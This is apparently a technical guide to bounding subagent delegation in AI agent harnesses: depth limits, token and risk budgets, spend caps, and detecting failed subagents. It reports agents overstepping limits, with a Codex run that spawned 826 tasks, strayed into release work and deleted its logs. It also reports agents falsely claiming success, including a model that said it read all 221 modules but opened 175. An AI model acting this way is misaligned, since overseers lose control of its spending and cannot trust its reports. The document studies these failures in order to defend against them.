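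The depth limit is stricter. At the limit, Claude Code removes the Agent tool from ordinary subagents, so they have to do the work themselves. A fork (a subagent that inherits its parent's conversation) keeps the tool but gets an error if it tries to use it.

### Defaults in Codex and OpenClaw

The three products have chosen quite different defaults.

| | Claude Code, November 2026 | Codex, June 2026 | OpenClaw, September 2026 |
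|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of subagents | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Children per agent | no limit | none listed | 5 active |
| Running at once | 20 per session | 6 open threads | 8 overall |
| Total | no limit | none listed | none listed |

Codex's defaults were the most cautious in June, when the root agent could start subagents but those subagents couldn't start their own. OpenAI recommended keeping this setting unless a task needed deeper delegation, and noted that the thread limit doesn't remove the cost and unpredictability of deeper trees.

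Some of these settings have probably changed since. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a user's configuration includes a setting that wasn't in the June documentation, `max_concurrent_threads_per_session`, set to two. The user also added a written instruction that subagents must not start others unless asked, and set the subagents' reasoning level below Ultra, the level at which OpenAI's models may delegate unprompted.

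Codex can start many subagents even with one layer. An experimental tool reads a spreadsheet file and starts one worker per row, so a 600-row file leads to 600 subagents. Each worker has 30 minutes by default. If six workers ran at a time and every one timed out, the batch would take 50 hours. A harness could count the rows and ask the user before starting.

OpenClaw allows the deepest trees by default. Its five levels and five children per agent match the example with 3,905 descendants, but the child limit counts only active children, so the total over a session can be higher. Users can raise the child limit to 20, which at depth 5 would allow over three million descendants at once, though the overall concurrency limit of eight would keep almost all of them from running.

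OpenClaw also applies a new depth limit to sessions that are already running. If an administrator lowers the limit from 5 to 2, existing subagents at depth 2 lose the tools for starting others. This lets the administrator keep a tree from getting deeper without stopping work already under way.

One case from July suggests how expensive uncontrolled delegation could become, although it rests on a user's report retold by a news site. According to *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026), the user asked an alpha version of Codex to check the interface of one part of a product. Codex reportedly created 826 child tasks from that prompt, moved into backend and release work, and used an estimated $78,000 of tokens, or about $94 per task. Cross reports that the agent deleted most of its logs, and quotes no response from OpenAI. It's unclear which limits applied in the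 alpha version, but a limit of six threads wouldn't have been enough, since 826 tasks can run six at a time in 138 rounds.

### Whether deeper trees give better results

The main argument for nesting is that it keeps each agent's context small. Suppose a task involves 100 files, and the report on each file is 2,000 tokens long. If the root agent starts 100 subagents, it reads 200,000 tokens of reports. If it instead starts ten coordinators that each start ten subagents, every coordinator reads 20,000 tokens. The root agent also reads 20,000 if each coordinator's summary is 2,000 tokens long.

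The drawback is ten extra agents and another round of summarising. If each summary independently keeps 90% of the important details, about 73% remain after three summaries.

There is more published evidence on running several subagents in parallel than on nesting them. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent started subagents to search different parts of a topic. On Anthropic's internal test, the system did 90.2% better than a single agent using the lead agent's model. But it had only one layer of subagents, so the result doesn't show whether a second layer would have helped.

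Nesting seems most useful when a subagent's task turns out, partway through, to split into independent parts. In the code review, for example, the root agent can't predict how many findings will need a verifier. However, it could manage with one layer of subagents by collecting the findings and starting the verifiers itself. This uses more of the root agent's context window, but it then receives each verifier's report directly.

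Adding subagents isn't always worth the cost, either. In September, Anthropic changed Claude Code's `/code-review` command for models without specially tuned settings. The command now uses shorter prompts within a single review instead of starting many review subagents. Anthropic published no comparison of the two approaches, so the change is only weak evidence that the extra agents weren't essential.

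Given this evidence, one layer is a sensible default, with a second for tasks that have a clear use for it. Little published work supports allowing five layers.

### Instructions and training as softer limits

A harness can also let the model choose the number of subagents, but the model needs some guidance to choose reasonably. Early versions of Anthropic's 2025 research system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, so Anthropic added rules to the lead agent's prompt that matched effort to difficulty. Finding a simple fact needed one agent and three to ten tool calls, a direct comparison needed two to four subagents, and complex research could use more than ten.

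Unlike a fixed limit, rules like these can adapt to the task. A limit of 20 is far too high for looking up a date and may be too low for surveying a whole field. But instructions don't guarantee that the tree stays a reasonable size. A model is most likely to misjudge the size of a task when the task is unfamiliar or the request is vague, which is also when a runaway tree is most likely.

Developers can also train this judgment into the model. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, to coordinate up to 100 subagents using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for behaviour that leads to good results. Early in training, Kimi received a reward for starting subagents, because models otherwise tended to do everything in sequence. It received another for subtasks its subagents completed, which discouraged it from starting useless subagents just to collect the first reward.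 Moonshot gradually phased out both rewards and kept the one for the quality of the final result.

This training was designed to make work faster, which can require a larger tree. Moonshot measured the length of a run by its critical path, which counts only the longest-running subagent in each parallel group. By this measure, ten subagents running in parallel for 20 steps each count the same as one that takes 20 steps, although they use about ten times as many tokens. A model trained this way may still need a firm limit on cost, even if it delegates skilfully.

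Instructions and training therefore work best when the harness also enforces a hard limit. They can keep ordinary tasks small, while the harness handles the rare cases in which the model's judgment fails. If a tree often reaches its hard limit, someone should review the instructions before raising the limit.

### Making each task smaller than its parent's

A depth limit is the same for every task, whether the task covers one file or a thousand. LCM (Lossless Context Management), a 2026 design for managing agents' context windows, instead uses a rule based on the task. Before starting another subagent, a subagent must state which part of its job it will hand over and which it will keep. If it would hand over everything, the harness refuses the request and the subagent must do the work itself.

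This prevents a simple kind of loop. A subagent asked to fix a bug might start another subagent for the same job, which starts a third, and so on until they reach the depth limit. None of them does any work, and each adds a summary that can introduce mistakes. Anthropic has also addressed this behaviour through the model, in a 7 July release that made Claude Code's subagents less likely to pass on their entire task.

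LCM's rule makes delegation end because each delegated task must be smaller than its parent task. If size is a positive whole number, such as the number of files a task covers, it falls by at least one at each step, so a task of size 100 can lead to a chain of at most 100 agents. If sizes could be fractions, they could keep halving and the chain might never end.

Few tasks have an exact size, so the harness has to rely on the model's description. A subagent could say it will keep "writing the final summary" and delegate the rest. That description would pass a simple check, but the next subagent would have almost the same job. Even when the descriptions are honest, a chain of 100 agents is too long to be useful, so a depth limit is still worth having as a backstop.

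The rule also doesn't limit the number of siblings, because it compares each subagent's task only with its parent's. An agent with 100 files could start ten subagents and give each the same 99 files. Each subagent could then start ten more with 98 files. Every task is smaller than its parent's, so the delegation would eventually end, but only after creating an enormous tree.

To limit the whole tree, the harness would need to add up the tasks as well as compare them. The sizes of all the children's tasks, plus the part the parent keeps, must not exceed the size of the parent's own task:

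```
kept(parent) + size(child 1) + ... + size(child k) ≤ size(parent)
```

If every agent keeps at least one unit of work for itself, a task of 100 units can involve at most 100 agents, however deep or wide the tree is, because no two agents can keep the same unit.

The stricter rule rules out giving the same file to two reviewers so that one can catch the other's mistakes, unless the original task counts that file twice. It is also hard to apply to work described in words. Money and tokens are much easier to divide because they are already numbers that a harness can add up.

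## Dividing a budget of money, tokens and risk

A budget needs a stricter rule than a grant of permissions. A parent can give several subagents all of its permissions and still hold them, but any money or tokens it gives one subagent come out of its own balance and can't also be spent by another.

### The conservation rule

Tokens follow the same rule as task sizes, with one more term for what the agent has already spent:

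```
kept + spent + lent ≤ received
```

Suppose the root agent in the code review receives 1,000,000 tokens. It lends 400,000 to the authentication reviewer and 200,000 to each of the other two reviewers. The authentication reviewer then lends 120,000 to each of its verifiers.

```
root agent                     received 1,000,000    keeps 200,000
├── authentication reviewer    received   400,000    keeps 160,000
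│   ├── verifier, finding A    received   120,000    keeps 120,000
│   └── verifier, finding B    received   120,000    keeps 120,000
├── database reviewer          received   200,000    keeps 200,000
└── API reviewer               received   200,000    keeps 200,000
```

The right-hand column adds up to 1,000,000. This works for any tree because each loan counts once as lent and once as received, which cancels it out of the total. The harness can therefore keep the whole tree within the root's budget by comparing each parent only with its own children.

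When a subagent finishes, its unused tokens go back to its parent. If verifier A uses 70,000 of its 120,000 tokens, it returns 50,000. The authentication reviewer then has 210,000 to use, with 70,000 spent and 120,000 still reserved for verifier B.

Suppose verifier B crashes after using 90,000 tokens. The harness should count the replacement's tokens against the original loan, which has 30,000 left. If that isn't enough, the reviewer can add some of its own 210,000. If the harness instead gives the replacement a fresh 120,000, the two attempts can use 90,000 more tokens than anyone authorised. When every restart gets a fresh loan of L tokens, n restarts allow total spending of (n + 1) × L. Five restarts would allow verifier B to use 720,000 tokens, far more than the reviewer received.

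A programmer borrowing from OTP can easily make the mistake of including a budget in the instructions for starting a child. The child then receives the full amount again at every restart. The harness should therefore keep the remaining balance outside the subagent, so that a crash doesn't erase it.

### When a reply goes missing

Returning unused budget is harder when the parent doesn't know what the subagent did. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give the example of a coordinator that is allowed two payments and lends one to each of two workers, A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. After a timeout, the coordinator assumes that A has failed and transfers A's allowance to B, which makes a second payment. Then A's original payment goes through, bringing the total to three payments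 on a budget of two.

A longer timeout wouldn't solve this, because the coordinator can't tell a payment that never happened from one whose confirmation is late. Zhu and Wang instead keep the amount out of use until the payment service either confirms the charge or proves that the request had no effect and never will. If neither happens, the system can write the amount off. Their ledger accounts for every unit:

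```
available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued
```

Units are quarantined when a request's outcome is unknown, committed when a charge is confirmed, and forfeited when the system writes the request off. In tests with crashes, duplicate messages and late completions, spending stayed within the budget. The tests also caught a deliberately faulty version that gave refunds after a timeout.

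The drawback is that part of the budget can stay reserved even though it bought nothing. The payment service also has to recognise repeated requests and reject new ones from an outdated attempt. If the reply to an ordinary model call is lost, a harness can simply charge the budget the most the call could have cost. The full ledger makes more sense for payments and other irreversible actions.

### Loans in L3M and Agent Contracts

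L3M, the harness written in Lean, lends each subagent "fuel", measured in model calls. It rejects any loan larger than the parent's remaining fuel. When a subagent retires, L3M returns the loan to the parent and recalculates the parent's account from the children still live.

To obey the conservation rule, only the unused fuel can become available again. If the whole loan did, a parent with 100 calls could lend them to one child after another, and each child could use all 100. The proof in Eisenach and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it covers only a single batch of loans:

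```
sum of the children's limits + parent's remaining fuel ≤ parent's limit
```

The proof shows that L3M divides a budget correctly once, but it does not cover a series of restarts. A proof for a whole run would also have to cover later loans, returns and updates.

Model calls are also a rough measure of cost. In the Terminal-Bench runs, L3M with a shell and Claude Code both made about 53 model calls per successful attempt, but L3M used 7.70 million tokens and Claude Code used 4.43 million. Agents given the same budget of calls can therefore use different amounts of computing.

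Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, set separate limits for tokens, web searches, time, money and other resources. The parent typically holds back 10–15% of the budget for coordination and unexpected costs. It divides the rest equally, by estimated difficulty, or according to what the subagents request. Unused budget goes into a shared pool:

```
available = reserve + sum over finished agents of (allocated − used)
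```

With 1,000,000 tokens and a 10% reserve, three reviewers would get 300,000 each. If one finishes after using 180,000, its unused 120,000 go back to the reserve, which grows from 100,000 to 220,000 and could cover another reviewer's restart. Subtracting what each agent used prevents the parent from allocating the same tokens twice. But a subagent that keeps failing could use up all the tokens its siblings left unused, so it makes sense to limit how much any one subagent can draw from the reserve.

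Ye and Tan tested the scheme on 50 research tasks, each with three agents sharing at most 100,000 tokens. They report that the system never violated the conservation rule when allocating the budget, but in one trial an agent allocated 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it.

In another experiment, one agent wrote code and a second reviewed it. With a contract, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, while the share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The saving probably came from two terms of the contract, halving the maximum number of revisions and telling the agents how much budget they had left. The contract also capped use at 50,000 tokens, but the cap itself can't explain the saving, because the reported average and variance imply that none of the 70 runs with a contract used even 30,000.

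### Why spending can exceed a cap

The agent that used 56,000 tokens shows why a cap may not keep an agent within budget. The harness usually gets a call's usage figures only after the call ends, so it can refuse the next call, but the last one may already have exceeded the budget.

Agents that share a budget can overspend it if they all check the balance before any of them records its spending. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced this with three subagents that shared 60 units, where a unit was $0.00001 and each call cost 23 units. All three subagents saw enough money and went ahead, spending a total of 69 units in each of 30 trials. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how often it happens in practice.

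The size of the overshoot has a limit. Suppose the harness starts a call only while recorded spending is below the cap B, and each of n running agents makes one call at a time. When the last call starts, at most n calls, including that one, are missing from the record. If no call can cost more than m, then:

```
total spending < B + n × m
```

Suppose input costs $5 per million tokens and output costs $25. A call that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 64,000 costs $1.00 + $1.60 = $2.60. With 20 agents running, spending could exceed a $50 cap by up to $52, bringing the total to almost $102. Stopping the agents at the cap doesn't recover the cost of calls already in progress. If the harness cancels a call partway through, it may not receive the final usage figure.

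The remedy is to reserve money before spending it. The harness works out the most a call could cost, then checks the balance and deducts that amount in one step that no other agent can interrupt. After the call, it returns any unspent money. Khan compared this method with the unsafe one and with dividing the budget among the subagents in advance. Each call needed a reservation of 31 units.

| Method | Budget | Subagents that ran | Units spent |
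|---|---|---|---|
| Check first, record after the call | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Reserve from a shared budget | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Divide the budget in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Divide the budget in advance | 100 | 3 | 69 |

The safe methods can leave money unused. With a budget of 60 units, the harness refused a second call because two reservations came to 62, although the two calls would have cost only 46. If it had waited for the first call's refund, it would have had 37 units left, enough for another reservation. Dividing the 60 units in advance gave each subagent only 20, less than a reservation, so none could start.

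Khan's default method for estimating costs reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. Counting tokens with the provider's tokenizer brought the ratio close to 1, but added roughly 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. Refunding the unused part of each reservation also reduces the waste. In a small test with a real agent framework and a $0.05 cap, the program spent $0.0404, completing 22 of 40 tasks and refusing the rest.

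A reservation protects the cap only if it covers the most a call can cost. Khan warns that some reasoning models can produce hidden reasoning tokens beyond the output limit the caller sets, and providers charge for them. Limiting the number of steps is not a substitute for a reservation. In a test of a retry loop, agent frameworks that limited steps or turns overspent in all 30 runs, as did two tools that checked costs after each call.

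Khan also collected 110 reports of budget problems from 21 open-source projects, and 63 of the reports were confirmed overruns. Retry loops accounted for 27 of the reports and delegation to several subagents for 11, though the two people who categorized them agreed only moderately. Khan searched specifically for budget problems, so these numbers don't show how common the problems are. They are still a good reason to put the check in the harness rather than rely on every programmer to write it correctly. Khan's library goes further by representing a budget as a value that a Rust program cannot copy, so code that gives the same budget to two subagents doesn't compile.

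### Alerts and hard limits

Limits set with the model provider are a useful backstop because they still apply if the harness miscounts, but some only send a warning. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a spend alert, which sends a notification and lets requests continue, from a hard limit, which makes requests fail. A monthly limit blocks further requests only if the administrator also turns on "Enforce a hard limit".

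Users have been confused about whether a spending limit blocks requests or only triggers alerts. When OpenAI introduced monthly project caps in 2024, Willison's *OpenAI* noted that the settings page said OpenAI would reject requests above the cap. A later post in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* quotes new wording, which said that requests would continue and the budget would only trigger alerts. In another thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a user reported spending $1,800 on a project with a $1,000 cap, and others disagreed about whether OpenAI had been enforcing caps at all. It is therefore safer to test a cap with a small amount before relying on it.

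Even OpenAI's current hard limits take some time to act, so spending can go slightly over. The documentation doesn't say how long the delay is, but a group of agents that spends $30 a minute would go over by $30 for each minute of it.

Anthropic also offers hard limits. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, requests fail once an organisation reaches a spending limit it has set for itself or for a workspace. Companies that route their developers' requests through Anthropic's gateway can cap each developer's spending by day, week or month. *Claude apps gateway spend limits* explains that the request that takes a developer over the cap still goes through, and the gateway blocks the next one.

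The gateway checks spending against a database. If the database is unavailable, the gateway lets requests through by default, which keeps developers working but stops enforcing the spending cap. Administrators can set `enforcement.fail_closed_on_error` to true to block requests instead, as Anthropic documents. Blocking seems better for agents that run overnight, when nobody would notice the overspending.

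These limits apply to an organisation, project, workspace or developer rather than to a delegation tree, so one runaway tree can use up the money for everyone else's work. A team can reduce this risk by giving an unattended tree its own OpenAI project with a hard limit. A limit may also leave out some of a session's costs, and at least one session has continued to spend outside its subscription limit.

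When a request exceeds OpenAI's hard spending limit, the API returns HTTP status 429, which services also commonly use for temporary rate limits. A harness that checks only the status might keep retrying, although the request will fail until someone raises the limit or a new month begins. The harness also has to check for an error code such as `project_spend_limit_exceeded`, which identifies the fault as persistent.

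### Large bills that somebody intended

A large bill doesn't necessarily mean something went wrong. In the 30 days to mid-May 2026, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, and a team of about three people used $1,305,088.81 worth of OpenAI's services. They ran about 100 copies of Codex, which made 7.6 million requests and processed 603 billion tokens, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. OpenAI, where Steinberger works, covered the cost as a research investment. The bill would have been about $300,000 if the team hadn't used a faster, more expensive mode.

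The Decoder's *OpenClaw founder Peter Steinberger runs 100 AI agents* describes agents that reviewed proposed code changes, looked for security holes, removed duplicate bug reports and wrote fixes. Some also listened to meetings and started work on features the team discussed.

Ye and Tan describe two agents that spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a bill of $47,000. That is about $4,300 a day, a tenth of the OpenClaw team's daily spending, but nobody had intended it. The 826-task Codex run, at an estimated $78,000, also cost far less than the OpenClaw work. An alarm set at $10,000 a day would have gone off for OpenClaw but missed the two looping agents.

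To catch runaway spending, the harness needs a record of how much a person meant to spend on each task. With a budget of $50 for a research question, it would have stopped the two agents within the first day, at their average rate of spending. The same check would have let a project with a million-dollar budget continue.

### A budget for harm

The damage some actions can do has little to do with how many tokens they use. An agent may need only one short call to deploy faulty code. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) therefore gives the whole delegation tree a budget for the probability of serious harm.

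Subagents can explore for free, as far as this budget is concerned, while they work in a sandbox that prevents the harm in question. They might write and test patches in a copy of the repository with no network access. The charge comes when one of them asks to do something irreversible in the real world, such as deploying a patch. If δ is the total budget and aᵢ the charge for action i, the system must satisfy two conditions:

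```
P(action i causes harm | everything known when the system approves it) ≤ aᵢ

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + ... ≤ δ
```

The probability that at least one action causes harm is then at most δ, because the chance that any of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. This is true even if the actions tend to fail together. With a budget of 5% and 1% deducted per action, the tree can take five actions.

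A parent can divide its risk budget among its children under the same conservation rule as for tokens. But an agent does not get back the risk budget it used on an action that turns out to be harmless. If it did, the agents could keep taking 1% risks forever, and after 100 independent ones the chance of at least one harm would be 63%.

The difficult part is estimating each action's risk after an agent has chosen it from several alternatives. Suppose half of the candidate patches are harmless and the other half each have a 2% chance of causing an outage. A monitor that assigns every patch a 1% risk is right on average. But the risky patches might also pass more tests, perhaps because they change more of the system. If the parent always picks the patch that passes the most tests, it will keep choosing risky ones. Five deployments would use up the 5% budget, while the true chance of an outage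 would be almost 10%. The estimate has to account for how the parent chose the patch, and in a deep tree several agents may have filtered the options in turn.

In Wang's method, a program called the governor handles each request to act:

1. It records the exact action and the agent requesting it, so that neither can change later.
2. It applies fixed rules, such as a ban on certain destinations.
3. It estimates the risk, taking into account how the agents selected the action.
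4. It refuses the request if the charge exceeds the remaining budget for that part of the tree.
5. Otherwise, it deducts the charge and allows the action once.

An action uses no risk budget if it is cancelled before it can affect anything outside the sandbox. After that point, cancelling it does not reverse the charge, and a retry needs a new estimate and a new charge. A supervisor that automatically retried a failed deployment would therefore use more of the risk budget with each retry.

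Wang ran a simulation to compare charging for each action with charging for each subagent at the start. With a 5% budget and a 1% charge, charging for each subagent allows only five, even if the parent will use just one of their results. Charging for each action allowed more candidates, and 14 was the best number. Over 100,000 simulated tasks, the average score, after subtracting a small penalty per candidate, rose 5.75%, from 0.697 to 0.737. However, the simulation assumed that the chosen candidate's charge was always valid, so it didn't test Wang's concern that choosing the best of 14 could make the risk estimate less reliable.

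A second set of calculations covered subagents that can pass on the authority to act. Each agent with this authority had a 0.5% chance of causing harm, and the tree had no depth limit. The result depended on the average number of children to which each agent passed this authority.

| Average number of children with authority | Chance of harm somewhere in the tree |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% |
| 1.0 | 9.68% |
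| 1.4 | 51.86% |

If each agent gives authority to an average of 1.4 subagents and the tree can grow without limit, making each agent safer hardly helps. Even with a 0.001% chance of harm per agent, the total chance of harm remains about 51%, because that is the chance that the tree grows forever, and an endless tree eventually causes harm. Real trees have limits, and with three layers of subagents, the same average gives about seven agents with authority, including the root, and at most a 3.6% chance of harm at the original rate. The calculation still supports letting many subagents explore while giving few of them the power to act.

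Wang's guarantee depends on accurate risk estimates, and the paper doesn't show how to obtain them for real agents. Until someone does, a harness can limit the number of irreversible actions instead. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, an agent may make at most 20 changes to a production system. This limit is cruder because a trivial change counts as much as a dangerous one, but the harness can enforce it without estimating probabilities.

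## Recognising that a subagent has failed

When a process dies in OTP, its supervisor receives a signal with the reason. A subagent often fails without producing such a signal. Its run normally ends when the model writes a final message instead of calling another tool. The harness records a normal finish whether that message is accurate, evasive or false, so the record doesn't show whether the task is done.

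Each kind of failure leaves different traces, so a harness needs several detectors.

| Failure | Detector | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends in an error | Exit status | Misses any failure in which the run ends normally |
| The subagent stalls | Heartbeat and timeout | Mistakes slow work for a hang |
| The subagent loops | Repeated-action check | Misses varied loops and flags useful repetition |
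| The run stops at a limit with partial work | Exit status and a required result format | Accepts a complete form with wrong contents |
| The subagent returns a false success report | Independent check of the work | Costs the most and may repeat the subagent's mistake |

### Errors and partial results

Errors from the model provider are the easiest failures to detect. According to Anthropic, if a server error or rate limit cuts off a Claude Code subagent while its parent is waiting, the parent gets any text the subagent had written, with a note that the task is unfinished. If the subagent had written nothing, or had only called tools, the parent gets the message `Agent terminated early due to an API error`, followed by the details. When a background subagent ends this way, Claude Code marks it as failed and sends the parent the name of the error and the subagent's last output. Claude Code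 also labels the output as partial when a subagent reaches its maximum number of turns.

Without these labels, partial work can look complete. A list of three security holes reads the same whether the reviewer checked all 40 files or stopped after 10.

As OpenAI documented in June 2026, Codex's experimental batch tool starts one worker per spreadsheet row and expects a single `report_agent_job_result` call from each. Codex marks a row with an error if its worker ends without making that call. The user can also require reports to follow a fixed format, with fields such as a file path, a risk rating, a summary and a follow-up action.

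*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of file reviews in which eight of 200 runs with two open-weight models delivered no review. Some of the eight ended with a message that work was still under way. All eight succeeded on a second attempt, so a rule like Codex's would have caught a fault that a retry could fix.

A required format can't show that the contents are true. For example, a worker that never opened the file can still enter "low" as its risk rating. Fields that the harness can compare with its own log, such as the list of files the worker read, give better protection against false reports.

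### Stalls and loops

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. A subagent's heartbeat can be misleading, because the harness may keep sending it while a call to the model hangs. The time since the last sign of progress, such as new text or a finished tool call, is more informative.

A subagent can be silent without having failed, for example while it runs a long test suite or waits for a person's approval or for its own subagents. The harness therefore has to record what each subagent is waiting for and set the time limit accordingly.

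A timeout is simpler because it needs no information about the work. But the 30-minute default for Codex's batch workers stops a healthy worker that needs 31 minutes, and lets one that hangs in its first minute occupy a slot for another 29.

A child's timeout should also be no longer than the time its parent has left, minus the time the parent needs to read the result. Suppose instead that the authentication reviewer and its verifiers each have 30 minutes, and the reviewer starts a verifier after 20 minutes. The reviewer will time out while the verifier still has 20 minutes left.

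A looping subagent keeps calling tools, so it passes any test for activity. The usual detector looks for repeated actions, such as five identical tool calls in a row. It misses a subagent that alternates between two searches, and it wrongly flags one that checks every minute whether a build has finished. It can also miss loops that involve more than one agent. In Ye and Tan's example, two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days, and they could have worded every question differently. The detector needs both agents' records to find such a loop.

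### SupervisorAgent

SupervisorAgent, a system from Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, combines fixed rules with a supervising model. An ordinary program examines every step an agent takes and calls the model only when one of these rules applies, in order of priority:

1. A subagent has delivered its final report.
2. A tool or a piece of code has returned an error.
3. The agent's step count has reached a multiple of eight, or its last five tool calls are identical.
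4. The result of a tool call is longer than 3,000 characters.

The thresholds of eight and five are for GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools. On most of the shorter benchmarks, Lin and colleagues used four and three.

The supervising model sees the overall task, the agent's own task, its recent actions and a summary of the latest step. If the program suspects a loop, the model also sees what all the other agents have done. It then has up to four options:

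- approve the step
- add a hint to the tool's result
- replace the result with a corrected or shorter version
- start another agent to verify the facts

The rule that applied limits the model's options. After an error, the model must intervene. For a suspected loop, it can only approve the step, which lets useful repetition continue, or give a hint. For an overlong result, it can only replace the text.

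One GAIA task was to find which meat a dog-harness company mentioned in a story on its website on a certain date. Without supervision, one search agent scrolled down ten times without finding the story, and two more also failed. In the supervised run, the supervising model told the agent to stop scrolling and search by date. The agent found the story and the answer, bacon, and the supervising model cut the agent's report from 47,902 characters to 1,438. However, the unsupervised agents were searching a different company's site, so the hint explains only part of the difference.

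Lin and colleagues added SupervisorAgent to an existing multi-agent system, Smolagent, and tested it on six benchmarks. The token figures include the supervisor's own use.

| Benchmark | Score without supervisor | Score with supervisor | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general questions) | 50.9% | 50.9% | −29.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 30.0% | 36.7% | −18.9% |
| GSM-hard (mathematics) | 74.3% | 75.5% | −9.0% |
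| HumanEval (programming) | 92.1% | 92.7% | −23.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 85.7% | 84.4% | −6.6% |
| DROP (reading) | 81.1% | 79.8% | −5.6% |

The evidence that supervision saves tokens is stronger than the evidence that it catches failures. The AIME gain is two problems out of 30. On GAIA, turning off error correction lowered the success rate to 47.9%, a difference of about five tasks. Shortening long results accounts for much of the token saving, which fell to 16% without it. Supervision also increased the average time per GAIA task from 234 to 321 seconds.

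Lin and colleagues describe several ways SupervisorAgent fails. When it condenses very long results, some over 200,000 characters, it can omit or invent important details. Its hints don't always break a loop, so it gives at most two per subtask. Weaker models constantly trigger the error rule with malformed tool calls, which adds to the cost. Stronger models can make subtle reasoning errors that no rule detects.

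The program can also miss false reports of success. It sends every final report to the supervising model, but mainly so that the model can condense it for the parent. The model may therefore shorten a false report without detecting that it is false.

### How common false success reports are

Agents often report success when they have failed, although the rate depends heavily on the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed attempts at simulated customer-service tasks. In 36% of them, the agent told the customer that it had done something, such as issuing a refund, when the database showed otherwise. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, agents claimed success in 76% of the failed runs in which they explicitly reported success or failure. These agents were not subagents, but a parent that reads only the final message relies on the subagent's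 word, as the customer relied on the agent's.

In the failed customer-service tasks, agents falsely reported success 45% of the time for airlines and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result. Agents may be less likely to report false success when someone else can see the outcome. But the data include only one such domain, so other differences between the tasks could explain the gap.

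*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports from real programming sessions. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every command it was supposed to run, because each began with a comment. A check that the file had changed would still have passed.

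Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files containing planted defects. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent said the review was complete, and in another 28% it didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5, for example, reported reading all 221 modules of a payments service, "not a sample". It had opened only 175 and missed a defect in one of the other 46. The researchers designed the tasks to make thorough review tedious, so the rates for everyday work may be lower.

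Work can also fail without any false statement or technical fault. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that spent six days on each of two unpublished research questions. They completed all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both papers, a failure that no test of the code would have detected.

### Checking the work instead of the report

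The most reliable way to check a subagent's work is to examine the result instead of its report. If a subagent says it fixed a bug, the harness can run the tests itself, and if it says it issued a refund, the harness can look in the database. This works only when a program can test the result, and passing tests don't rule out failures in cases the tests don't cover.

For a review or a research summary, the harness can compare the subagent's report with a record of its actions. Smyth and colleagues checked whether at least one line unique to each file had appeared in a tool's output. This check needs no model and would have exposed the false claim about 221 modules. Claude Code saves each subagent's transcript in a separate file and can run a user's script whenever a subagent finishes, so a team could automate a similar check.

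An agent can open a file without reading it carefully. Among the runs that opened every file, 18% read less than half of the lines. Even when all the evidence for a defect had appeared in an agent's context window, the agent failed to report the defect 17% of the time.

Records also help to find the cause of a failure. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how users complained that Anthropic's research system missed information that was easy to find. Until the developers added tracing, which records each step, they couldn't tell whether the system's subagents were writing poor queries, choosing poor sources or running into faulty tools.

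A model can compare a report with the record when fixed rules can't. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to extract each claim and look for supporting evidence in the transcript. It scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The same model scored about 80% when it was given the transcript and asked only whether the report contained unfaithful claims. Telling the checker which errors to look for therefore made a large difference. But the team wrote the error categories and also labelled the test reports, so the detector may do less well on reports labelled by others.

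### Missed failures and needless restarts

A stricter detector catches more failures but also rejects more good work. Advani trained a small program to recognise false successes from the words in a transcript, then measured how many it found as it flagged more runs. About 7% of the runs in this comparison were false successes. The table applies the reported rates to 1,000 runs.

| Share of runs flagged | False successes found | False successes missed | Good runs flagged |
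|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 34 | 14 |
| 10% | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 20% | 62 | 8 | 138 |

If the harness restarted every flagged subagent, going from 10% to 20% would mean 100 more restarts to catch 12 more failures, or about eight restarts for each. That is worthwhile only if a missed failure costs more than eight restarts. More generally, if p is the probability that the work is wrong, M is the cost of accepting wrong work and R is the cost of a restart, restarting makes sense when:

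```
p × M > R
```

If a restart costs $2 and a mistake would cost $100, the harness should restart a subagent when there is more than a 2% chance that its work is wrong. If the mistake would cost only $4, the threshold is 50%. This calculation assumes that the restart fixes the problem, so it overstates the value of restarting when the fault is persistent.

A harness can avoid many needless restarts by using the lightweight detector only to choose which runs get an independent check that takes more compute. At the 10% setting, it would run 100 of these checks instead of 1,000 and restart only the subagents that failed them. The 20 false successes that the detector missed would still get through.

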